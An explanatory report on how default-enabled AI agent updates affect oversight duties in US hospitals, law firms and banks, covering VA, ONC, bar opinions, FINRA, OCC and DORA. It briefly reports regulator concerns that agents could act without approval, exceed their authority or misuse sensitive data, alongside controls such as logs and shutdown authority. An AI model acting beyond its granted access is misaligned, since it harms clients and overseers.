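VA leaders defended the difference by comparing the chat tools to search engines and stressing that users were responsible for how they used the tools. The inspector general called the comparison flawed. Unlike a search engine, which finds existing pages, a chat tool can turn a visit transcript into a new entry for the patient's record.

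The department had classified each product by its intended purpose. If it had classified them by actual use, a doctor who pasted a transcript into Copilot Chat would have worked under the same safeguards as one using the scribe.

The White House budget office had also instructed VA's leaders to remove bureaucratic requirements that held back innovation. One leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair objection to having a central committee approve every prompt, but the same instructions required safeguards in proportion to the risk. VA had left individual clinicians to manage that risk without telling them how often the tools made mistakes.

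To illustrate what those mistakes might be, the inspector general cited a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues. It found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations (invented content), 44% of which could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what should have been there. The study did not test VA's tools, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

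VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and when the inspectors searched it for mentions of AI, they found none. This is very weak evidence about safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify records that AI had helped to write. Someone investigating a wrong dose would have found the note but not learned whether AI had helped to write it. The official responsible for AI at VA's National Center for Patient Safety said they had met only once about AI with the office that runs the health system's digital services.

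The inspector general described a risk but reported no case in which the tools had harmed a patient. The inspectors objected to unsupervised clinical use, not to the software itself. They used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals.

Copilot Chat changed before the inspector general published the findings. During the review, neither tool could search the web, so both relied on out-of-date knowledge. VA has since reported that web search is on in Copilot Chat, so an assessment of it from the winter would already need revising. Web search may make its answers more current, but web queries could fall outside the business associate agreement unless VA has negotiated different terms with Microsoft.

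VA replied in May 2026. It agreed in principle to define which clinical uses it permits, and fully agreed to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to build AI into its patient safety programmes. It aims to do all three by April 2027. The planned guidance will cover testing before deployment, monitoring, training and penalties for inappropriate use. VA also promised to update its list of these tools as staff get new capabilities, which would help it catch changes such as the addition of web search.

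The patient safety centre now has a representative on the committee that assesses AI, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. The department did not offer to withdraw the chat tools from clinical use while it writes the guidance.

### Why a change to a medical device gets more scrutiny

Medical devices get the kind of outside review that VA's chat tools lacked. If a company sells AI that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates it as a device. The manufacturer must assess each change to the software, and generally needs the FDA's permission before releasing one that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA can also approve a plan in advance for what the manufacturer may change later and how it must test the result.

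A device manufacturer first judges for itself whether a change is significant, much as Microsoft decides which of its updates to label high-impact. Unlike Microsoft, the manufacturer has to document its reasoning, and the FDA can inspect the file and take action if it disagrees.

Software that only drafts notes usually falls outside these rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that many decision-support tools in record systems do too. Their vendors can release a new model without prior federal review. The hospital has to reassess the risk itself, and HIPAA's requirement to evaluate changes doesn't cover whether the notes are correct.

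An update can move a product closer to the boundary of FDA regulation. AI Charting is doing clerical work when it queues a blood test that the doctor has just mentioned. If a later version proposed a drug that nobody had mentioned, it would be giving clinical advice. Whether the FDA would then regulate it would depend partly on whether the doctor could see the reasons for the suggestion and judge them independently. A hospital that reads release notes only for privacy changes could easily miss this kind of change.

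Applying medical device rules to every note-writing feature would be excessive. Vendors would release corrections more slowly, including those that make notes safer, and a doctor can usually spot a badly formatted history. The case for outside review is much stronger for features that suggest orders, since the patient may get the suggested test or drug.

### The end of federal model cards

Hospitals have also had information about some of these tools through the certification of record software by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the certification programme as voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so vendors have a strong reason to join.

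Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the vendor will maintain it. This summary is often called a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

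ONC abolished the model-card requirement in a rule known as HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. GAO gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December, so the requirement remains in force for about three more weeks. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven, but ONC still chose not to keep the model-card requirement.

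The rule also affects what happens after an update. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that vendors will no longer have to regularly review and update the cards and their risk management practices. Federal certification will also no longer check whether vendors monitor model drift, the tendency of a model to become less accurate as patients or treatments change.

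ONC mainly argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also said that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. Privacy and security requirements remain in place.

A large majority of commenters opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. Their argument seems stronger, because a committee deciding whether to turn on a sepsis alert has reason to read about its training data, even though a doctor in the middle of a night shift does not. In the federal survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, so the cards had many potential readers.

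ONC's reliance on the FDA is also weak for tools the FDA doesn't regulate. Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is the only minimum federal requirement left for them. That rule addresses unfair treatment, so it may not cover a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

The cards described predictive tools, so a feature that only drafted notes may never have needed one. They also contained the vendor's own account of its product, so a hospital still had to find out how the tool worked on its own patients. Vendors can continue to publish the information voluntarily, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it, including after each update, will have to require it in the purchase contract.

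In its 2025 SAFER guides on using record systems safely, ONC still recommends that hospitals do "real-world testing and monitoring with local data" and include AI experts on oversight committees. Hospitals will now be guaranteed less information about the vendor's own testing when they plan theirs.

### What the Joint Commission asks, and how a hospital could test a note-writer

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health and technology organisations. The VA inspector general lists the guidance's seven elements, each of which has practical implications when a product like AI Charting changes.

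| What the guidance asks for | What a hospital could do when a note-writing agent changes |
|---|---|
| Formal AI governance | Give a named committee the decision on new functions |
| Privacy and transparency for patients | Tell patients that software is listening and what it does |
| Data security and limits on use | Check who receives the recordings and how long they keep them |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | Recheck a sample of notes after the update |
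| Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | Let staff report a dangerous draft without exposing who was involved |
| Risk and bias assessments | Compare errors across accents, languages and patient groups |
| Education and training | Show doctors the mistakes that testers found |

Voluntary reporting works only if staff know AI was involved. VA's empty search results show why a hospital should mark AI-drafted notes in the record before asking staff to report problems with them.

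A hospital can also learn from how often people overrule the software. Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer approves treatment in advance, recorded this. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Many approvals depended on human review, but this isn't an error rate, since the AI may have been meant to refer difficult cases to clinicians.

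For AI Charting, the equivalent would be a count of how often doctors correct a draft or delete a suggested order. The count is hard to interpret alone, because a low count may mean that the drafts are excellent or that doctors have stopped reading them.

Scripted consultations would help to tell these apart. Two staff members act out an invented patient's visit from a script that includes, for example, an allergy, a blood test the doctor orders and a drug the doctor mentions but decides against. A third person compares the draft with the script and counts anything the software invented, left out or ordered wrongly.

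The hospital may need hundreds of scripts to show that serious errors are rare. If it tests 100 notes and finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 notes and no serious errors, the upper limit falls to about 1%. A small independent hospital is unlikely to run that many tests alone, but several hospitals with the same record vendor could share the scripts and divide the work.

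Staff reading from a script will speak more clearly than a frightened patient in a noisy emergency department, so the hospital should also review some notes from real visits. The scripts are most useful for comparing versions of the software. If the hospital records the acted visits and replays them to the software after an update, it can see whether the new version misses an allergy that the old one caught.

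## Law firms and client confidentiality

Clients give law firms instructions about which software to use on their records, which patients rarely do with hospitals. Some clients forbid generative AI unless they agree to it in writing. When a vendor turns on an agent by default, the firm may break a client's instruction that the vendor has never seen.

### The duties that an update touches

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into the rules that bind their lawyers. Three of them matter most when an agent arrives in a firm's software:

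- Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of the technology a lawyer uses.
- Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without permission, and requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access or disclosure.
- Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise assistants who aren't lawyers, including outside companies that help with the work.

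Under the official comments to Rule 1.6, quoted in the Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 2025-05* (2025), a leak does not violate the rule if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. What is reasonable depends partly on how sensitive the information is, how likely a disclosure is, what further safeguards would cost and how much they would hamper the legal work. A lawyer working alone can therefore meet the standard with fewer safeguards than a firm with its own IT department. But a firm that never reads its vendor's notices would struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable.

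In 2021, the ABA recommended that lawyers turn off the listening function on smart speakers. Some of these devices listen for commands by default, so the manufacturer could overhear a confidential call. The Washington bar applies the same reasoning to consumer AI products, saying that lawyers must understand the features and change them if necessary.

### When a client has to agree

In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into a "self-learning" tool, which learns from what users type and could later reveal it to someone else. A lawyer who asks a general question without using client information doesn't need consent.

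The client's consent has to be specific. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, quotes the ABA's list of what a lawyer must tell the client. It includes why the lawyer wants to use the tool, what kinds of information the tool will disclose, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool will help. General permission to use AI in an engagement letter is not enough, according to the ABA, because it covers none of these points.

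Updates weaken general consent wording further. Suppose a client agreed in 2024 that its lawyers could use AI in Word to redraft paragraphs, and the same product later gained an agent that searches the firm's email and files. The client could not have weighed the agent's risks before it existed, so the firm should ask again if using the agent requires consent.

Microsoft says it doesn't train foundation models on customers' data, so most of Copilot is probably not self-learning in the ABA's sense, and a firm may be able to accept many updates without writing to every client. But the ABA warned that a self-learning tool can carry one client's information into another client's work even if only one firm uses it. An agent that searches the firm's whole document store can do the same even if it isn't self-learning.

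The Illinois ARDC encourages firms to go further than the ABA's minimum. For ordinary confidential information in a business-grade tool, it suggests telling clients about the AI and letting them opt out. For sensitive personal information, it suggests stronger safeguards, informed consent or both. It also accepts that firms may become unable to disable some AI features, and says they should then rely on enterprise-level protections where possible.

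A law firm that has promised a client an opt-out from AI tools may struggle to keep that promise if the vendor removes the setting it depends on. For example, a firm might have used KnowledgeAgentScope to keep Copilot in SharePoint away from one client's files. Once Microsoft retired that setting, the firm would have had to find another way to keep its promise or discuss the promise with the client again.

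### What bar authorities expect of firms that use agents

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. To remain competent, lawyers must periodically reassess what AI systems can do, because those systems change, but the guidance sets no interval. The Washington bar gives a more useful trigger for review, noting that a vendor's change to its terms can affect when the next one is due. A firm could treat any notice of a new agent the same way.

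California also tells lawyers to limit which email, files and calendars an agent can reach, because a badly configured agent could disclose one client's information in another client's matter. It says lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own without appropriate safeguards and human review. By that standard, the web queries Copilot sends to Bing deserve attention, even though each contains only a few words.

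The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) illustrates how an agent differs from an ordinary generative tool. The tool drafts a response to an opponent's request for documents when a lawyer asks for one. An agent might detect that someone has opened a new file, draft the response, email it to the client and enter the deadline in the calendar, all without further instructions. The bar advises firms to define in writing what an agent may do alone, check its activity logs regularly and require a documented human review before it acts.

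Copilot in Word comes closer to passing that last test than Copilot in Excel because it waits for approval of its edits, while the Excel agent doesn't. Even in Word, the firm would need a record of the review. A firm that follows Alabama's advice should hesitate to let the Excel agent work on a client's damages calculation.

Alabama also reproduces ten "commandments" for legal agents proposed by Steven Cordero of the law firm Akerman. One would stop an agent from opening non-public information unless the lawyer expressly told it to. Copilot Cowork asks before it sends an email but not before it searches the mailbox, so it probably wouldn't comply. A check before the agent opens information protects client confidentiality better than a check before it sends an email, because the agent can mix two clients' information before it sends anything.

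Bar authorities differ on which rule requires lawyers to supervise an AI agent. Alabama treats AI as a non-lawyer assistant under Rule 5.3. California bases the duty to supervise technological agents on competence. Oregon applies Rule 5.3 mainly to the company that provides the agent, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The practical difference is small, because all three expect a lawyer to check the work. Under Alabama's approach, a firm has to supervise an agent that arrives through a default update as it would a non-lawyer assistant, even though nobody at the firm chose it.

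Oregon's advice on vendors is the most useful for a change like Claude's arrival in Copilot. The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) concerns agents that deal with prospective clients, but it warns generally that a vendor may build its product on other companies' software. Those companies could receive confidential information in ways the vendor's own policy doesn't describe. Lawyers should therefore check the underlying suppliers too, and recheck them periodically.

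On 22 December 2025, the New York City Bar issued Formal Opinion 2025-6 on AI that records, transcribes and summarises conversations with clients. Diaz and Forbes (2026), in *Ethical ramifications of using AI in attorney-client conversations*, explain that the ethics committee compared these tools with older forms of recording, which bar authorities already discouraged. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6* lists training and supervision among the lawyer's duties. If the client uses AI, the lawyer should set expectations in the retainer agreement and warn the client about confidentiality and privilege.

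Even a secure, accurate note-taker can make people less candid. 2Civility, an Illinois site on professionalism in law, points out that lawyers may be less willing to discuss weaknesses in a case when they know software is recording, and clients may hold back facts that matter. A firm that gets a note-taking agent through an update should therefore leave it off for client calls until the lawyer and client have agreed to use it.

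Much of this guidance is advisory, and the underlying rules have changed little. California's proposed AI amendments would revise only the official comments to the rules, according to the Daily Journal. Individual lawyers therefore have to decide how to respond reasonably to each update.

### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

The duty of confidentiality covers all information about a client's case. Attorney-client privilege is narrower and lets a client withhold certain communications with a lawyer from a court or an opponent. These communications must be between client and lawyer, be confidential and remain so, and have the purpose of obtaining or giving legal advice. A client who shares one with an outsider can lose the protection. A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation.

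In February 2026, Rakoff (2026) considered in *United States v. Heppner* whether a defendant's exchanges with a publicly available AI system had either protection. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on possible defence arguments, which his lawyers had not asked him to do. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home around the time of his arrest in November 2025.

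Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, held that prosecutors could read the documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. The exchanges weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train Claude on it and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner had sought legal advice was a closer question, but Rakoff decided that against him too, because Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

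The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither requested the documents nor put their own strategy into them. Heppner had also typed in some information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that this waived any privilege in it, just as telling another outsider would have.

The ruling doesn't mean that a lawyer who uses AI automatically gives up privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) calls that reading an overstatement. Rakoff didn't decide whether privilege would have applied if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, but he wrote that Claude might then arguably have worked like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, whom the privilege can cover. He also didn't consider a law firm's enterprise account, which would normally have a different contract.

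A firm can't treat *Heppner* as settled law for the whole country, because other judges can disagree with it. Rakoff himself disagreed with an earlier decision from the same court on work product. In the same month, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached a different conclusion about material generated with publicly available AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026).

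Some commentators had compared using Claude to typing in a cloud word processor, but Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged. Lawyers usually worry instead about losing the privilege that a letter of advice to a client already has. If an agent in Word reads the letter, a court would have to decide whether the firm has used a tool or shown the letter to an outsider. Opponents could cite *Heppner* for the second view, but the contract covering the agent could well lead to a different answer.

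### Why a consumer account differs from a firm's service

Rakoff's finding on confidentiality depended heavily on the terms Heppner had accepted. Enterprise contracts typically forbid the provider to train its models on what customers enter, as the Alabama State Bar explains, while free versions of the same tools generally lack that protection. A firm with such a contract has a much stronger claim that it expected its documents to stay confidential. The firm still has to read the terms, because the Washington bar warns that a vendor's promise of confidentiality isn't enough unless it meets the lawyer's own duty.

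A British tribunal drew a similar distinction between ChatGPT and "closed" AI tools after a solicitor admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, Judge Fiona Lindsley said this placed the information in the public domain, breached client confidentiality and waived privilege. Lawyers who did this would have to report themselves to their regulator. She said Microsoft Copilot, a "closed" tool, could summarise documents without these risks.

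DAC Beachcroft describes *Munir* as the first case in which an English court or tribunal addressed the issue directly. The tribunal's remarks on confidentiality were broader observations in a case about something else, so they may carry less weight than a ruling on a disputed claim of privilege. The tribunal also overstated what happens to the data, because typing a document into ChatGPT doesn't publish it on the internet. Goodwin (2026) offers a more useful reading of the distinction, as one between tools that keep and use what people upload and tools that don't.

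*Munir* supports the vendors' argument that approved assistants keep staff away from free chatbots. But a service closed to the public can still change which companies process its data or which files it searches. When Lindsley recommended Copilot, Microsoft had only recently added Anthropic as a subprocessor. Copilot had also been summarising emails labelled confidential, despite customers' rules against it, a fault that LawFuel's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Read Your Confidential Emails* called a wake-up call for law firms.

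An enterprise agent also creates new records. Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and answers, and Alabama warns that an opponent may be able to obtain such records in litigation. If an update gives every lawyer an agent, the firm needs to decide how long to keep these records, and it needs to include them whenever it has to preserve evidence.

Law firms rarely publish their software settings, and it is hard to find public accounts of a named firm turning off a default AI feature. Bar associations have responded more openly. After Microsoft added Copilot to Windows, the Oklahoma Bar Association told lawyers that they could try it for tasks such as planning a holiday but should not give it client information. This was sensible advice for an assistant that has access only to what a lawyer types, but it wouldn't be enough for an agent that can search the firm's files, because a harmless question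 could bring up a client's document.

### A client that forbids generative AI

A hypothetical firm of 80 lawyers represents a maker of medical pumps in a patent dispute. The client forbids the use of generative AI on its work without written consent. The firm has Copilot licences, and the patent team has complied by not opening Copilot. Updates then make the editing agent the default in Word and put a Copilot button on the SharePoint site that holds the client's files.

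The client's instruction takes priority over the firm's view of the risk. Rule 1.6 normally lets a firm weigh the cost of a safeguard, but the official comments also allow a client to require more protection than the rule does. The State Bar of California says that lawyers must follow client instructions restricting AI. A firm can try to persuade the client to change an instruction, but it can't ignore one just because Copilot seems secure.

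The firm first needs to establish what has happened:

1. **Who has the agent, and since when.** Two lawyers on the team may have received it weeks apart.
2. **What it can read.** An agent limited to the open document poses a smaller risk than one that searches the whole firm's email and files.
3. **Whether anyone has used it on the client's information.** The firm should check the audit log and stored answers for all its lawyers, not only the patent team. A colleague working for someone else might have asked Copilot for a sample licence clause and received one based on the pump maker's contract.
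4. **Which companies received the data.** Microsoft tells customers to verify the status of its AI subprocessors because some are on by default. The firm should also look for web queries, which its data protection terms with Microsoft don't cover.
5. **What the instruction means.** California notes that many legal research and document review products already contain some AI. The client may have intended to ban chatbots, or it may have meant every one of these tools.

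The lead partner, the administrator and everyone working on the dispute need to know at once, so that nobody clicks the new button while the firm investigates. Whether the firm must also tell the client depends on what it finds.

| What the firm finds | What it should tell the client |
|---|---|
| The agent was on, but nobody used it on the client's information | Probably not a required report, but a short note is prudent, and the firm needs written consent before any use |
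| The patent team used it to edit a document | Which document, what the agent did and whether the firm has stopped using it |
| A colleague's answer drew on the client's files | What information appeared, who saw it and whether it reached another client |
| A web query contained the client's information | What the query contained and which company received it |

Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to consult clients about how they do the work, and a client that demanded written consent has shown that it cares how the work is done. The firm may also have to notify the court or the opponent. The Washington bar notes that court orders and agreements between the parties can restrict what a lawyer may share with an AI tool. If Copilot processed the opponent's secret designs that a court had ordered the firm to protect, the firm would have to check whether the order required it to give notice.

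The pump maker, the firm's client, has asked to give its consent in writing, so the firm can't treat its silence as consent. Microsoft may be able to add a subprocessor if the firm simply doesn't object, and it can switch to a new default on a fixed date while the client's answer is still no.

Separating the client's files would help but wouldn't be enough. Restricted Content Discovery on the client's SharePoint site should keep its documents out of Copilot's answers to other lawyers. This addresses the most serious risk, that the client's information will end up in another client's work. It doesn't cover emails with the client, copies in a lawyer's OneDrive or a call transcript saved elsewhere. It may also not cover a document that a lawyer has already opened in Word, since the control limits how people find files.

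Separation also protects only the files, but the client has forbidden using generative AI on its work. A lawyer who describes the patent dispute from memory and asks Copilot for arguments has broken that instruction without opening any client documents.

The firm could remove Copilot from the patent team. This is the most reliable option for a team that works only for the pump maker, as long as the firm also blocks Copilot Chat, which doesn't need a Copilot licence. But Copilot is licensed per person, so a lawyer who works for five clients would lose it for all five because one had refused it. The firm could instead give that lawyer a second account without Copilot for the pump maker's work, but this would be clumsy and would depend on the lawyer using the right account each time.

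In the long term, the firm would do better to ask the client for a narrower permission, such as one that lets the agent edit an open document but not search the client's other files or use the web. In its request, the firm should give the particulars that the ABA lists, name the functions it wants to use and state that any new function will need fresh consent. Before sending the request, the firm should confirm that its administrator can enforce each limit, because the client would be entitled to rely on them.

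## Banks and brokerage firms

Brokerage firms must be able to show a regulator what their staff told customers, even years later. If an agent writes to customers or takes notes on what they said, the firm has to supervise what the agent writes and keep much of it. Banks have long tested the models they use for lending and similar decisions, but in April 2026 the US banking regulators left agents out of their guidance on this testing.

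### A client call, a summary and an email

Suppose an update to a brokerage firm's meeting software adds an agent that summarises client calls and drafts follow-up emails. A broker and a client discuss selling some bonds. When the call ends, the summary is already in the team's shared folder and a draft follow-up email is in Outlook.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, intends its rules to apply equally to all technologies. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA advises firms evaluating generative AI tools to consider how they will comply "prior to testing and deployment". An agent that is on by default will be deployed before the firm has evaluated it, unless the firm finishes its evaluation within the vendor's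 notice period.

Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a brokerage firm must keep the business communications it sends and receives for at least three years, including messages between its own staff. This covers the firm's emails even when an agent drafted them. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, AI output can count as correspondence or as a retail or institutional communication. FINRA treats a written message as correspondence if it goes to no more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message that goes to more than 25 in that period is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor generally has to approve in advance.

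| What the agent produces | Must the firm keep it? |
|---|---|
| Follow-up email that the broker sends | Yes |
| The same email to more than 25 retail clients within 30 days | Yes, and a supervisor generally has to approve it first |
| Summary that the broker sends to the client or a colleague | Yes |
| Summary that stays in the broker's own notes | Less clear, but prudent if the firm may rely on it later |
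| Draft email that the broker deletes unsent | Probably not under Rule 17a-4 |
| Prompts and a log of the agent's actions | Rule 17a-4 doesn't name them, but FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs |

An agent makes it easier to cross the 25-person limit by accident. If the broker asks the agent to explain a bond to everyone who has called about it, the agent may draft 30 slightly different emails. Each looks like a private letter, but the firm would be wise to treat them as one retail communication and send them to a supervisor before they go out.

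Because firms must keep records, they also keep the agent's mistakes. Suppose the client only asked what selling would cost, but the summary in the shared folder records that the client agreed to sell. The broker can correct it, but the firm should keep both versions, because deleting the first could look like tampering if the client later complains. Brokers should check these summaries the same day, while they still remember the call.

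The summary may also contain the client's income, debts and account numbers. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* notes that the SEC's Regulation S-P requires written policies on administrative, technical and physical safeguards for customer information. If the agent sends the call to a company that did not previously receive such data, the firm needs to check whether those policies still describe how that data is handled.

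A firm that buys an agent from a vendor is still responsible for supervising it. Brokerage firms must maintain supervisory systems for activities they outsource, according to *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. US banking regulators have similar guidance, which calls for checking vendors before signing a contract and monitoring them throughout the relationship. A firm's 2024 approval of a vendor is therefore weak evidence that the firm is supervising an agent the vendor added in 2026.

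### What FINRA advises on agents

In its 2026 report, FINRA warned that agents could act without human approval, exceed their authority, misuse sensitive data and reason in steps that nobody can trace. It added that general-purpose agents may not know enough about the securities business. Its advice on agents mostly listed issues for firms to work out, such as where to require human review and how to track an agent's decisions. In January 2026 FINRA was still asking firms how they used agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

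FINRA's latest report, published on 7 December 2026, is more concrete. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists several of the practices FINRA suggests. A firm that uses Copilot could check each one against what the software does.

| Practice FINRA suggests | What a firm with Copilot should check |
|---|---|
| Narrow system access | Which files the agent can open with its user's permissions |
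| No reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems | Whether the agent can work in a browser where a broker is signed in to one of them |
| Detailed activity logs | Whether the logs separate the agent's actions from the broker's |
| Clear authority to shut the agent down | Who can turn it off, and whether the setting still works |

Almazora reports that criminals increasingly steal brokers' logins to the platforms of clearing firms, which settle trades, because one login opens every account the broker handles. Copilot Cowork in the Edge browser could reach the same accounts if the broker is already signed in to the platform. A firm that turns Cowork on should first block it from those platforms.

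The 2026 report also suggested that firms record which version of a model they used and when. This is difficult when the vendor chooses the model, as Microsoft does for Copilot in SharePoint. A firm investigating a run of bad summaries might know the date of each one but not whether a new model had caused them.

A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The true share may be higher, because a firm could have Copilot Chat through its Microsoft 365 subscription without considering itself a user.

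FINRA's suggestions are not binding, and a small firm with one low-risk agent may not need all of them, but Rule 3110 requires a firm's supervision to be reasonably designed. If an agent changed a customer's account, a firm that had never restricted the agent's access would have trouble arguing that it met that standard.

### Why the banks' model guidance leaves agents out

Banks use models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk management means keeping an inventory of these models, testing them and monitoring how well they perform. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on this in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance.

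The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

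An agent can still create something the guidance covers. If a loan officer asks Copilot in Excel to forecast defaults and it builds a complex statistical model, the guidance may cover the forecast even though it doesn't cover Copilot itself. Now that the editing agent is the default for licensed users, people who have never heard of the bank's model inventory can create models that belong in it. The bank could ask staff to register any forecast they intend to use for a decision, whether a person or an agent built it.

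A good argument for the exclusion is that banks designed their testing for models that stay the same long enough to test, and Copilot would have changed several times before a bank finished a typical validation. But the exclusion also leaves banks with the least detailed model guidance for the software that changes most often.

Agents are still subject to supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that excluded AI tools must still meet the general risk management and governance expectations for banks. Regulators can also criticise inadequate model risk management when they link it to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. In practice, a bank has no standard procedure to cite when it has to explain why its controls were adequate.

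In April, US bank regulators said they planned to ask banks formally about their use of AI, including agents. By June they were questioning banks privately but not yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

### What a bank examiner may ask

On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework fills part of the gap in the April guidance, as it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the guidance leaves out.

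Its first component is a defined and documented purpose for each system, including what the bank permits it to do. An agent that arrives through an update comes with the vendor's description of what it can do, but the bank still has to decide what to use it for. If the vendor's description is "Copilot can draft and send messages", for example, the bank could document the permitted use as "Copilot may draft replies to routine branch enquiries, and an employee sends them", which an examiner can check.

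The OCC (2026) also suggests that banks can classify risk by possible consequences, how much authority they give the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

By this method, an update can raise a product's risk even if the underlying model stays the same. When Copilot in Excel went from answering questions to editing workbooks, banks gave it more authority. A bank that had classified Copilot as a low-risk assistant should have classified it again then.

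Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks would still be sensible to prepare for its questions.

Many smaller banks will face different examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A community bank with one compliance officer is unlikely to have prepared written answers about an agent that appeared the week before.

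### How EU law treats a software change

Supervisors in the US and Europe are now scrutinising banks' AI agents, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026). European supervisors can rely on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which deals directly with software changes and has applied to banks, investment firms and insurers since January 2025.

Article 9 of DORA requires financial firms to have documented procedures for changes to their technology, including software and security settings. Firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change in a controlled way. Most firms must also assess the risks of each major change. Under DORA's procedure, approval comes before implementation, whereas HIPAA's duty of evaluation has no deadline.

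For example, Microsoft is due to switch on Claude in Copilot on 9 December 2026 for a bank in Frankfurt that has never made a choice about it. If the bank does nothing, its software will change with no test or approval on file. It could instead choose "No users" before that date, let a small group test Claude, and then record a decision for everyone else.

Under DORA, a bank remains responsible for its own compliance when it uses an outside technology provider. This applies even though the software is Microsoft's own system and Microsoft tests every change itself. A bank can't test a worldwide service before Microsoft releases it, but can at least control the settings and use Deferred release where Microsoft offers it.

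The EU also supervises some vendors directly. In November 2025 the European financial supervisors named Microsoft among the first critical technology providers under DORA. The supervisors can make recommendations to these companies, including on rolling out updates. They can therefore raise a problem with a default once, on behalf of every bank that uses the product.

### The Community Bank disclosure

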